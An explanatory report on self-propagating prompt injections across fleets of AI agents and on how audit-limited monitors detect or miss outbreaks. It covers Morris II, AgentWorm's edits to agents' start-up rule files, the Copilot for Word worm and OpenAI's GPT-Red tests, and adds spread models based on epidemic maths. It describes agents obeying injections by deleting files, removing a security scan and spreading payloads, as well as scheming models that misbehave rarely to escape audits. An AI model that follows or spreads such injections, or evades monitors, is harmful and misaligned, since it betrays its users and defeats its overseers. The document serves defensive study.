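# Self-propagating prompt injections and the monitoring of many AI agents at once

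## Prompt injection, fleets of agents, and monitoring with a limited number of audits

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. It picks a step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until the task is finished. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user. A *prompt injection* is an instruction planted in such content, which the agent follows as if its user had given it. A *self-propagating injection* also makes the agent copy the injection into messages, files or memory that other agents will read, so it spreads much like a computer worm. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with a test worm called Morris II.

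Companies that run many agents watch them with automated monitors and send a small number of suspicious cases to human reviewers. This arrangement suits a model that rarely but deliberately does something harmful. A self-propagating injection instead causes hundreds or thousands of agents to do the same wrong thing in the same week because they read the same text. Whether the monitoring can handle that depends on how both the monitoring and the injections work, including why language models follow instructions in text from strangers.

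### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page or file the agent has opened. Labels may mark where a web page begins and ends, but the labels are tokens too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may treat that order as part of its task.

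Older technologies also mixed data with commands, and they mostly solved the problem by separating the two. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes telephone networks that carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A 1980s standard prevented this by moving the signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's input separate from the command, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

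A language model does not separate instructions from data. Inside it, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that a less privileged party can trick into using its privileges.

Developers can still make prompt injections less likely to succeed, for instance by training models to prioritize trusted instructions over anything they find in data. In July 2026, OpenAI claimed a sixfold cut in failures for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. "Direct" usually means that the attacker writes to the model instead of leaving text for it to find. OpenAI measured this itself, and some failures remained.

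### From planted text to a tool call

An attack through planted text involves a user with a legitimate task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) stresses that the source has no authority to direct the agent. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a simple example in which a user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One email, from an attacker, contains text that misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them out.

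The agent opens that email because its user asked it to. The email's text then enters the same sequence as the user's request, and the model goes on to search the mailbox and send a message, both of which it has permission to do. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken any software, which is why David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The damage therefore depends on those tools, and ranges from a bad summary if the agent can only summarise web pages to lost money if it can make payments.

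Attackers can plant prompt injections in many places. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and the responses of other programs. OpenAI, writing about its Atlas browser, adds calendar invites, forums and social media posts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches of the public web that found such injections. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The 32% is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how many injections there were, and some of what Google found was pranks or harmless advice. The security firm Forcepoint found an injection with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, written for any agent able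 to pay. Neither company saw a sophisticated coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that somebody is using tools to produce injections in bulk.

It is less clear how often agents comply. The survey cites tests of commercial coding agents in which attacks succeeded 50 to 80% of the time. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Newer models probably resist such attacks better. A fall from 50% to 5% would be a great improvement for a single user, but an operator with 10,000 agents that all read the same text would still have 500 agents comply on average. The actual number could be far from that average, since copies of one model may well all comply with the same text or all resist it.

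### Instances, fleets and the text they share

An *agent instance* is one running copy of an AI agent, with its own context (the text available to the model), tools and permissions. A *fleet* is all the agent instances that one operator runs. Fleets can be large. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

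Instances of the same agent do not automatically see each other's contexts, so an instance that reads a poisoned email is at first the only one affected. The text can reach other instances through whatever the operator has set up for them to share. Operators usually have them share a lot, because agents that share nothing must repeat each other's work.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional AI travel agent that shows most of the connections. A main agent talks to the customer and delegates to two subagents. One researches hotels and flights on outside websites, and the other looks up company documents in a retrieval database, a store from which an agent pulls the passages that best match its question. A second database keeps bookings, user profiles and records of past conversations. Suppose (this is not Amit's scenario) that a hotel's web page contains an injection.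 The research subagent reads it, and if the text survives into the subagent's report, the main agent reads it too. If the main agent's conversation is then saved to the second database and another instance later consults the record, that instance also reads the text, without having opened the hotel's page.

Prompt injections can therefore spread through messages between agents and through retrieval databases. They can also spread through shared files, since a team's coding agents may all load the same project notes when they start. Pipelines are another route because each agent's output is the next one's input, so every later stage reads something of what the earlier stages wrote. Anthropic counts orchestrating other agents and automated pipelines among the ordinary uses of Claude Code, its coding agent.

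*Shared memory* is any store of notes that agent instances write during their work and that other instances, or the same agent after a restart, load into their context. Operators add it so that agents remember a user's preferences or the lessons of yesterday's task. It also gives an injection *persistence*, which is survival after the agent's context is cleared. If an operator restarts a misbehaving instance, the injection returns when the instance loads the notes.

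An injection can reach many instances without copying itself. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an attacker can seed instructions across many web pages or documents and compromise multiple agents without any direct contact. A thousand instances that each open the same page end up in the same state as a thousand that passed the text to one another. Taking down the page ends the first kind of attack, apart from whatever the agents have saved, but when instances pass the text along, every infected instance becomes a new source.

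### Monitors and the audit budget

A *per-action monitor* is a program or model that gives each proposed or completed action a suspicion score. The operator decides what happens at each score. Most actions go ahead, the monitor holds or blocks the most suspicious ones, and trusted reviewers read the records of some cases to judge what the agent was doing. The *audit budget* is the number of flagged actions these reviewers can examine in a given time.

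Anthropic has published figures for its own fleet, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Every action passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. In August 2026 that monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to something over 21,000 blocked actions in the month. A separate offline monitor examines activity after the fact. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human being. That is one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and a far smaller share of everything the agents did. (Fifty is the number that people received; they might have had time for more.)

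The narrowing is needed because monitors raise false alarms, and even a low false alarm rate produces many alarms when there is a lot of harmless activity. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives a rate of 1% for one deployed system, though that system judges conversations for misuse, not the actions of agents. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags. Automated layers therefore filter the activity first, and people with limited time review what remains. It is difficult to say how much misbehaviour the layers miss, because companies test their offline monitors on staged transcripts of misbehaviour, and GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that outsiders cannot judge the monitors' overall effectiveness from the published results.

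A budget of 50 audits makes sense if harmful actions are rare. One reason to expect this is that the threat many safety researchers worry about most is *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its operators did not give it. If a scheming model misbehaved at every chance, its operator would soon notice and retrain or withdraw it, so it has reason to misbehave only occasionally. Reviewers then have to find a handful of harmful actions among millions of harmless ones. Fifty audits may be enough if the monitor ranks those few actions near the top. The ranking is the difficult part, and a monitor that does it better lets reviewers catch more with the same 50 audits.

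When harmful actions outnumber audits, even a perfect ranking can't get them all reviewed. If 2,000 harmful actions arrive in a week, a perfect monitor ranks them above everything else, but reviewers with 50 audits can read only 50 of them.

### How an injected agent differs from a scheming one

An injected agent follows an instruction that somebody wrote and left where the agent would read it. The same model does its job properly when given text without the instruction. The operator can therefore look for the injection's *carrier*, the message, file, memory entry or software package in which it travels, and delete it. A scheming model has an aim of its own, presumably as a product of training, and removing injected text does not remove that aim. An operator who catches a model scheming therefore has reason to doubt every instance of that model.

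A prompt injection works through the context, so all the instances that read it receive the same instruction, often within hours of each other, and the ones that fall for it all act on it. This is *correlated compromise*, the failure of many instances together from one shared cause. Instances of a scheming model all have the same weights and so, perhaps, the same disposition, but their contexts differ and each acts only when the opportunity looks good, so few act on any given day.

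An injected agent also has no reason to limit how often it acts. It mistakes the planted instruction for its user's and carries it out at the first opportunity, and again after a restart if the text is in a file that it loads. A patient attacker might write an instruction to act rarely. This is harder with a self-propagating injection, because each new copy requires some instance to send a message or write to a file, and a monitor can score that action.

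Scheming is covert by definition, whereas with prompt injections the concealment is mostly in how the instruction is delivered. Help Net Security describes attackers shrinking the text to a single pixel or burying it in a page's metadata, so that people overlook it but the model still reads it in full. The agent that obeys has been deceived, and it has no motive to deceive anyone else unless the injected instruction requires it. Its actions may still look normal. OpenAI observes that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, such as a routine request that seems to come from a colleague, and that filters on incoming text usually miss them. Such a request is likely to produce tool calls that also look routine. A monitor that gives one of these calls a low suspicion score will probably do the same for the rest, because they are nearly identical.

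### Two questions to ask of a monitor

These differences split monitoring into two tasks. The first is stopping each harmful action. The second is *outbreak detection*, which means noticing that a self-propagating injection is present in a fleet.

A monitoring system can fail to prevent the harm from an injection but still reveal that it is spreading, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose an injection reaches 3,000 instances, each of which sends a confidential file to an outside address, and the monitor only flags these actions. Reviewers read 50 cases and confirm all of them, but the other 2,950 files have also been sent. The system has failed badly at prevention, yet an attentive reviewer could realize that something is spreading after seeing the same odd paragraph in just two transcripts. If the monitor instead blocks all 3,000 actions and logs each one separately, no files leak. But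 if nobody compares the log entries, the injected text stays in shared memory, and the next action it causes may score too low to be blocked.

Anthropic's two internal monitors correspond loosely to the two questions. The online monitor acts on single decisions before they take effect, and the company says that its monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Its product for outside customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is based on a similar division. For customers who wanted no data kept, older safeguards screened each request separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that an attack can consist of several requests that each appear harmless. The article mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents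 and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The newer system stores activity for a time and searches it for patterns.

Anthropic built that system to guard against misuse and against agents that exceed their users' intentions, and nobody has reported how it would perform against an injection that copies itself. It is also limited by how many alerts people can review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the alerts go to the customer, whose own security staff must review them. Still, one alert that somebody reads and understands may be enough to detect an outbreak, whereas preventing one requires a correct decision on every action.

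## How an injection copies itself from one agent to another

An injection spreads only if an agent that obeys it also puts the text where another agent will read it, and that second agent then does the same. The cycle has five steps: the injection enters an agent's context, the agent performs a harmful task, the agent copies the injection into an output, the injection reaches the next agent, and it persists.

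OpenAI published a simple example on 25 September 2026, in a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and arrange the next session. The email contained an injection, which entered the agent's context when the agent opened the message. The harmful task was trivial. The agent replied in Spanish, which its user had not requested, and quoted the whole email, so the reply carried the injection to the recipient.

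The example stops there, but if the recipient's own agent had read the reply, the injection would have reached a second agent. Mail programs also keep sent and received messages, so the text would have stayed in both mailboxes, where any agent that searched them later could find it. In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) points out that OpenAI's published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents.

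OpenAI found these injections by deliberately testing its own models. It had trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models so that it could fix their weaknesses before release. In June 2026, while using this method to train GPT-5.6, it also required the attacking model to make the target repeat the injection in an output that others could read. The attacker did this with email, files and code comments. In one case, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, an agent removed a security scan from a build script, the file that controls how source code becomes a finished program. A longer attack in the workplace chat service Slack led an agent through several messages that each seemed relevant to its task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

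The agents compromised by the email and file attacks ran on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack agent ran on GPT-5.5. All the attacks took place in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effects outside it. The examples show that an automated attacker can find self-copying injections that work against fairly recent models, but they don't show that one would spread. OpenAI now includes self-copying among the attacks it trains against and expects its future models to resist it better.

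### Three ways of copying

An injection can be copied in three ways, which involve the model to different degrees. Ordinary software may store the text verbatim, as a mail program does with every message it receives. The model may reproduce the text because the injection instructs it to, as in OpenAI's email example. Or the model may accept the request as sensible and pass it on in its own words, as an employee passes on a request from a manager.

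Morris II, the 2024 test worm, spread by being stored verbatim and by instructing the model to reproduce it. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named it after the Morris Worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. They built an email assistant that saved incoming mail in a retrieval database and searched it whenever it drafted a message. The attacker sent one email, which the assistant's software stored without any decision by the model. When the user later asked for a draft on a related subject, the database returned the attacker's email as relevant background. The injection in that email made the model add private information from other emails to the draft, along with a copy of the injection. The recipient's assistant then stored that message in its own database.

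The email program set the recipients of each message and the injection could not change them, so the private information went to the user's correspondents, not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails researchers often use as data. When the model received 20 stored emails as background, about one draft in five both leaked information and contained a full copy of the injection. Most of the failures occurred because the database did not return the infected email, so it had no effect on the draft.

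*Prompt Infection*, another paper from 2024, applied the idea to agents that work together inside one system. An agent puts the injection into its message to the next agent, which reads it as input. The injection can spread without a mailbox or database because the agents already pass messages to each other.

In a later case, from 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy showed that an injection could spread through Copilot for Word, Microsoft's widely used writing assistant. *AI Worming through Word* (Willison, 2026) quotes his summary of the attack. An attacker hides instructions in a document, which a user later gives to Copilot as source material. Copilot may then follow the instructions, alter the text it is drafting, and copy the instructions into the new document. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) gives the example of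 a market analysis from the internet that changes the figures in a financial report, which then affects further reports. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the injection kept spreading after Måløy removed the original file because the new document also contained it.

Måløy told Microsoft about the problem on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. In early April, a new version of Copilot's editing feature blocked his original wording, but he found other wording that worked, and a second attempt at a fix also failed. He published on 28 July, after 144 days, and held back the text of the injection, as The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports. According to Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026), there is no public evidence that anyone has used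 the attack against a real organisation, and nobody has shown that merely opening or sharing an infected document triggers it. A person has to choose the document as a source, so the worm copies itself only when somebody starts a new piece of writing. That probably makes it slow, and it leaves copies scattered among ordinary business files, where people have little reason to look for them.

Restating is the hardest kind of copying to recognise. Agents summarise conversations, compress their notes and rephrase updates before forwarding them, and any of this could remove an injection. To test whether an attacker could prepare for this, Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, ran an automated search for texts whose effect survives summarising and paraphrasing. The resulting texts kept more of their instructions to persist and spread than ordinary injections did, although the exact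 wording still tended to get lost. They report this trend without figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If it is large, it matters for outbreak detection, because two restated copies of an injection may not share a single sentence.

### AgentWorm: the whole cycle on a working platform

Morris II ran on an assistant that its creators had built for the purpose. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead used OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines to give an AI agent access to files, a command line and chat accounts. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active instances in April 2026. Its agents often take part in group chats with people and other agents, and they can install *skills*, add-on packages that anyone may publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. ClawHub scans packages for malware but does not require anyone to review them.

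The researchers left OpenClaw's code and default settings unchanged and ran it on an isolated network. To persist across sessions, AgentWorm first gets the agent to edit a file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The edit adds a harmful task to do at start-up and a standing rule to pass the injection on when the agent is active in a shared channel. When the agent restarts, it reads both as part of its own instructions.

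An infected agent could pass the injection on by posting a link to a web page containing the instructions, recommending a skill whose set-up steps make the edit, or writing the instructions directly in the chat. The harmful task was to collect information about the host computer, waste its computing resources, or fetch further commands from an address the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues tried all nine combinations of route and task 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

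Each trial started with one agent that the researchers had infected. This agent then talked to a second agent without human help, in up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. A trial counted as a success if the second agent edited its file, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the injection in its answer to a harmless prompt. By that standard, 63% of trials succeeded.

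| Model | Web link | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Skill packages had the highest overall success rate, at 82%. GLM-5 resisted most links and direct messages but followed a package's set-up instructions nine times out of ten. One plausible reason is that installing a package normally involves following its instructions, so the request looks like a normal part of the task. The 82% may overstate how often the whole route succeeds, because Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. The figure may therefore leave out the step in which an agent decides to install the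 package.

The attack succeeded more often when it was repeated. It worked against Kimi-K2.5 in 22% of trials on the first attempt and in 40% after up to three attempts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 54% to 78%. An agent in a busy channel could receive the same injection many times from different senders, so a test that tries each injection once will tend to make a model look safer than it is in a fleet.

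The type of harmful task affected the success rate less than the route did. The rate was 69% for collecting information, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching commands. But the task evidently does matter for some models. When GLM-5 received the injection as a direct message, the attack worked in 62% of trials when the task was collecting information and in 16% when it was fetching commands. The paper's conclusion that the worm's success depends entirely on the route is therefore too strong.

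An agent may also refuse the harmful task and still spread the injection. Kimi-K2.5 often edited its file and then declined to run the suspicious command after the restart. It passed the injection on in 55% of trials but completed all the steps in only 40%, which implies that in about 15% of trials it spread the text without doing the harm. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. They are hard to catch with a monitor that checks each action for dangerous commands, because they never run one. The visible signs are an edited text file and a chat message, which agents also produce in routine work.

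A successful trial shows that a newly infected agent emits the injection. The researchers tested separately whether the infection would spread further. They started 90 chains and followed each for up to five *hops*, where a hop is one transmission from an infected agent to a new one. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skill packages, 4.1 through links, and 3.0 through direct messages. The paper's default model is Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five, and the researchers name no other model for these chains. Chains among more resistant agents would probably be shorter.

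Zhang and colleagues also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design. Hermes scans skill packages before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original versions every time. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw. The weakness is therefore not unique to OpenClaw, though the lower rate suggests that design choices affect how often the worm succeeds.

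The test network was quieter than a real one. In a normal group chat, the injection would compete with other messages, and a person might notice one agent asking another to edit its settings. None of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a fleet built on a newer model might resist the injection much better. According to the paper, the injection would probably spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop outside the laboratory. The results are stronger evidence that the full cycle works on software people use than of how often it would work.

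### Why files loaded at start-up matter

When an agent starts, OpenClaw loads files that include a description of the agent's personality, its operating rules and its accumulated notes. OpenClaw does not check who wrote these files, and the agent has permission to edit them.

That permission lets outside text become a standing instruction. An injection first arrives as a message from a stranger, which a well-trained model may treat with suspicion. Once the agent has copied it into the rules file, the agent reads it at the next start along with the instructions it is supposed to follow. A model that has learned to prioritize its standing instructions over outside text would then prioritize the injection too.

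In each of 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted an infected agent five times, and the injection was always still in the file at the end. The agents repeated the harmful task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the injection had arrived. An operator who restarts an agent because it behaves oddly may therefore see it behave normally once or twice and wrongly conclude that the restart worked.

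Zha and Wang looked for files of this sort in three open-source agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools. They do not name the frameworks because the maintainers were still working on fixes. They used a program to trace which stored text could return to a model's context, and found 31 places that an agent could write to. The frameworks presented text from 26 of these places to the model as part of the user's request, and text from the other five as part of the standing instructions. Agents followed injections more often when they appeared in the user's request, although Zha and Wang describe compliance only as "high" for these and "lower" for those in the standing instructions. They suggest that training leads models to treat a user's request as a direct command, and standing instructions more as background.

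Zha and Wang worried most about files that hold scheduled tasks. Some frameworks wake an agent at regular intervals to check a list of pending work. If an injection gets onto the list, the agent will read it at the next interval without anyone sending a message or opening a document. Zha and Wang argue from this that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an AI agent, whereas security engineers usually worry more about who can alter a file. An altered notes file does nothing until an agent loads it, but then it can influence everything the agent does next.

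They also changed one framework's permissions to see how the parts of the cycle depended on each other. An agent that could not send messages stayed infected but did not infect others, while an agent that could not write files passed the injection on but lost it when the session ended. So an infection can spread quickly through a fleet even if no agent stays infected, and one that does not spread can still remain in a single agent for months.

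Consumer assistants have a similar weakness in their saved memories. The security firm Radware found a ChatGPT attack it called ZombieAgent, in which an injection in an email or file could save itself to the assistant's memory. Another version could spread through the victim's inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

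Some companies already write to assistants' memories for commercial reasons. Microsoft (2026) identified more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that try to make an AI assistant remember the company as a trustworthy source or recommend it first. These prompts are not worms, because they do not copy themselves, but they show that people outside laboratories have found it useful to make instructions persist in an assistant's memory, and that the tools for doing so are freely available.

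### Why text decays and links do not

AgentWorm's direct messages weakened as they passed from agent to agent, because a language model wrote each new copy and models tend to rephrase. An order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions for editing the file became vaguer. This happened even though the attack included a step for checking each copy against the original. Each hop succeeded 74% of the time on average. If that rate stayed constant, about 22% of chains would complete all five hops.

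When an infected agent sends a link, it only has to reproduce an address. The next agent downloads the same page from the same server, so the hundredth agent in a chain would read exactly what the first one read. A skill package works the same way, because every agent installs it from the marketplace. Each hop succeeded 86% of the time for links and 96% for packages. The text had not changed, so the failures came from agents that did not comply.

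Copies are more accurate when the injection relies on a single page or package, but somebody can take that source down. Text that agents pass along has no central source to remove, though its copies are less reliable.

Copies of text can also be much more durable, as they were in Morris II. Through the eleventh hop, over 90% of outputs contained an identical copy along with some private information. By the twentieth hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model had in its context. Only identical copies counted, so the rate of working copies may have been higher.

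The different tasks probably explain most of the gap. The Morris II model had to repeat a passage that the researchers made sure was in its context at every hop. AgentWorm's direct messages had to get an agent to edit its own rules, and that agent later had to find the text again and write it out for another agent. The wording had more chances to change, and each change could make the next agent less likely to comply. Zha and Wang's search for injections that survive summarising targets this weakness, so an operator would be unwise to rely on an infection fading by itself.

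### From one framework to another

AgentWorm had to be rewritten to work on Hermes. Zha and Wang tested whether an injection could cross between frameworks without such changes. An infected agent posted a message in a shared channel, and an agent running on a different framework read it, saved it to its own files and passed it on. They report chains of three infected agents within each of the three frameworks, and one chain of three that crossed between them. Each chain began with a single message from an account with no special privileges and spread without further human intervention.

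A conventional worm usually depends on a flaw in a particular program, so machines with different software are safe from it. An injection depends on an agent's ability to read instructions, save notes and send messages, which most agent frameworks provide. Running several kinds of agent may therefore protect an operator less than running several kinds of ordinary software would. An injection can also spread between agents that belong to different operators if they share a Slack or Telegram channel.

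Zha and Wang also had an infected agent with few permissions send the injection to one that could run commands and use the network. The second agent acted on it with its own, greater permissions. An attacker might therefore reach a well-protected agent by first infecting a minor one that reads public messages, if the protected agent trusts messages from the agents it works with.

Zha and Wang's evidence is weaker than AgentWorm's. They mostly record whether an attack worked, and they don't say how many trials they ran for the chains. They report 100% compliance for two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small and old by the standards of 2026. Their tests show that an injection can cross from one framework to another, but not how often this would happen.

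### Carriers compared

The type of carrier in these attacks affects how an infection spreads and what an operator would have to search. An injection may need more than one carrier. A chat message, for instance, can bring it to a new agent, but the injection needs a file or a memory entry to outlast the session.

| Carrier | Who writes it | Who reads it | Are the copies exact? | Does it survive a restart? |
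|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email in a retrieval database | An agent drafts it, and the mail program stores it | The recipient's agent, when the database returns it | Usually, though errors build up over many hops | Yes |
| Message in a shared channel | An infected agent | Any agent in the channel | No, the wording drifts | Only if an agent saves it elsewhere |
| Web page reached through a link | The attacker | Any agent that follows the link | Yes, all agents read the same page | Yes, while the page stays online |
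| Skill package | The attacker, through a marketplace | Any agent that installs it | Yes | Yes |
| Word document | Copilot, while drafting for a user | Copilot, when a user picks the document as a source | Close enough to work again | Yes |
| Start-up file | The infected agent | The same agent, at every start | As exact as the text that reached the agent | Yes, in all 90 restart trials |
| Scheduled task file | The infected agent | The same agent, at the next scheduled run | Not always, since agents may restate the text | Yes |
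| Assistant's saved memory | The assistant | The same assistant, in later conversations | Not always, since the assistant may save a summary | Yes |

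## How far and how fast an infection spreads

Once agents can pass an injection to one another, the size of an outbreak depends largely on the *reproduction number*, R. This is the average number of further agents that one infected agent infects, and epidemiologists use the same number for diseases. It is the product of three quantities:

R = k × p × D

The average number of agents that each infected agent infects, R, is k × p × D, where k is the number of agents it contacts per hour, p is the chance that a contact causes infection, and D is the number of hours it stays infectious. Suppose an infected agent messages four others an hour, one message in 20 infects its recipient, and the operator clears the agent after ten hours. R is then 4 × 0.05 × 10, or 2. If the operator cleared agents after four hours, R would fall to 0.8, even though each message would be just as likely to infect its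 recipient.

When R is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller on average than the last, and the outbreak dies out. The total number of infections is the starting number divided by 1 − R. At an R of 0.8, 100 infected agents infect 80 others, those infect 64, and the total comes to about 500. An attacker who can reach many agents directly may therefore do considerable damage even with an injection that spreads poorly.

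When R is above 1, infections multiply. At an R of 2, one infected agent leads to two more, then four, and the tenth generation contains 1,024. The number of infected agents grows in proportion to e^(rt), where t is the time in hours and r is (R − 1)/D. With the figures above, r is 0.1 per hour, so the number doubles about every seven hours.

This exponential growth slows down because more and more messages reach agents that already have the injection. If I agents out of a fleet of N are infected, only a fraction 1 − I/N of contacts can cause a new infection. The number of infected agents then changes at the rate

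dI/dt = k × p × I × (1 − I/N) − I/D

The first term counts new infections. The second counts the agents that the operator clears, which can be infected again. The solution is an S-shaped *logistic* curve that levels off when a share 1 − 1/R of the fleet is infected. In a fleet of 10,000 with an R of 2, that is 5,000 agents. Starting from one infected agent, it takes about 46 hours to reach 100 (1% of the fleet), 85 hours to reach 2,500 and 107 hours to reach 4,500.

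R alone does not determine how fast an infection spreads. An injection in a busy chat channel and the Copilot for Word worm could both have an R of 2, but the first would probably spread much faster.

### One chain and many branches

Suppose that each exposure succeeds with probability 0.63, AgentWorm's overall success rate. If each infected agent exposes only one other, the infection has about a 10% chance (0.63⁵) of surviving five hops. If each exposes two others, R is 1.26. There are then 32 possible five-hop paths, each with about a 10% chance of being complete, so on average the fifth generation contains about three infected agents, and later generations contain more.

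Early on, chance strongly affects whether an infection spreads. With two exposures per agent, both of the first agent's attempts fail 14% of the time, and about 34% of outbreaks eventually die out by chance. If ten agents are infected at the start, the chance that all ten chains of infection die out is about two in 100,000. An operator who has seen one infection die out therefore can't conclude that R is below 1.

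A trial's success rate only roughly approximates p. An AgentWorm trial could include several attempts, so it could amount to more than one contact. But asymptomatic carriers counted as failures, even though they still contribute to R.

Low success rates can also be misleading if they come from weak attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

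### Agent Smith: the mathematics in a simulation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of these dynamics, used images instead of text. It simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half of the agents asked questions and the other half answered. The attacker gave an agent an image with small computed changes that made the model behave harmfully. When an infected agent asked a question, it showed the image to its partner, which stored it in an album of recent images.

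Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Gu and colleagues derive this equation:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The division by 2 is there because an agent asks questions in only half of the rounds on average. The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ, which is the same condition as R ≤ 1. An infected agent makes half an infectious contact per round, each contact transmits the infection with probability β, and the agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). If β > 2γ, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β.

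The equation also implies that large populations offer little protection. If every contact succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. An attacker compromising one agent per round would need 999 million more rounds.

In the largest simulation, nearly all of the million agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's opening figure presents this as the result of infecting one agent, but according to the experimental section, the researchers put the image into 1,024 agents to reduce computation. Based on the researchers' equation, starting with one agent would probably have taken about 14 more rounds, so the mistake hardly affects the conclusion.

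Agents stayed infected for less time when their albums held only the last two images, because new images soon pushed the infected one out. In one version of the attack, 54% of agents with two-image albums showed harmful behaviour in the 16th round, compared with 88% of agents with six-image albums.

The mathematics remains more relevant than the attack. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, and the ordinary text injections that Gu and colleagues tried for comparison infected no agents. Real agents also do not meet at random, as the agents in the experiment did.

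### Mind viruses in a team of six

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, provides better evidence about text. The study uses the term "mind viruses" for ideas or goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. These include beliefs as well as self-propagating injections that tell an agent to do something. In the experiments, agents spread mind viruses mostly by persuading each other in ordinary messages.

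In the first experiment, six agents shared a programming project. They took tasks from a queue, worked on the same files, and could message each other. One of them had the *payload*, the text that carries the mind virus, in its standing instructions and could only send messages. The other five had normal instructions and a private memory file. Each agent had 30 turns.

Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The other two were that AI should dominate humans and that a particular country should dominate the world. The researchers used the language model Kimi K2.5 to write variations on a pool of payloads. They tested how well each variation spread, kept the best ones and repeated the process, typically for nine generations.

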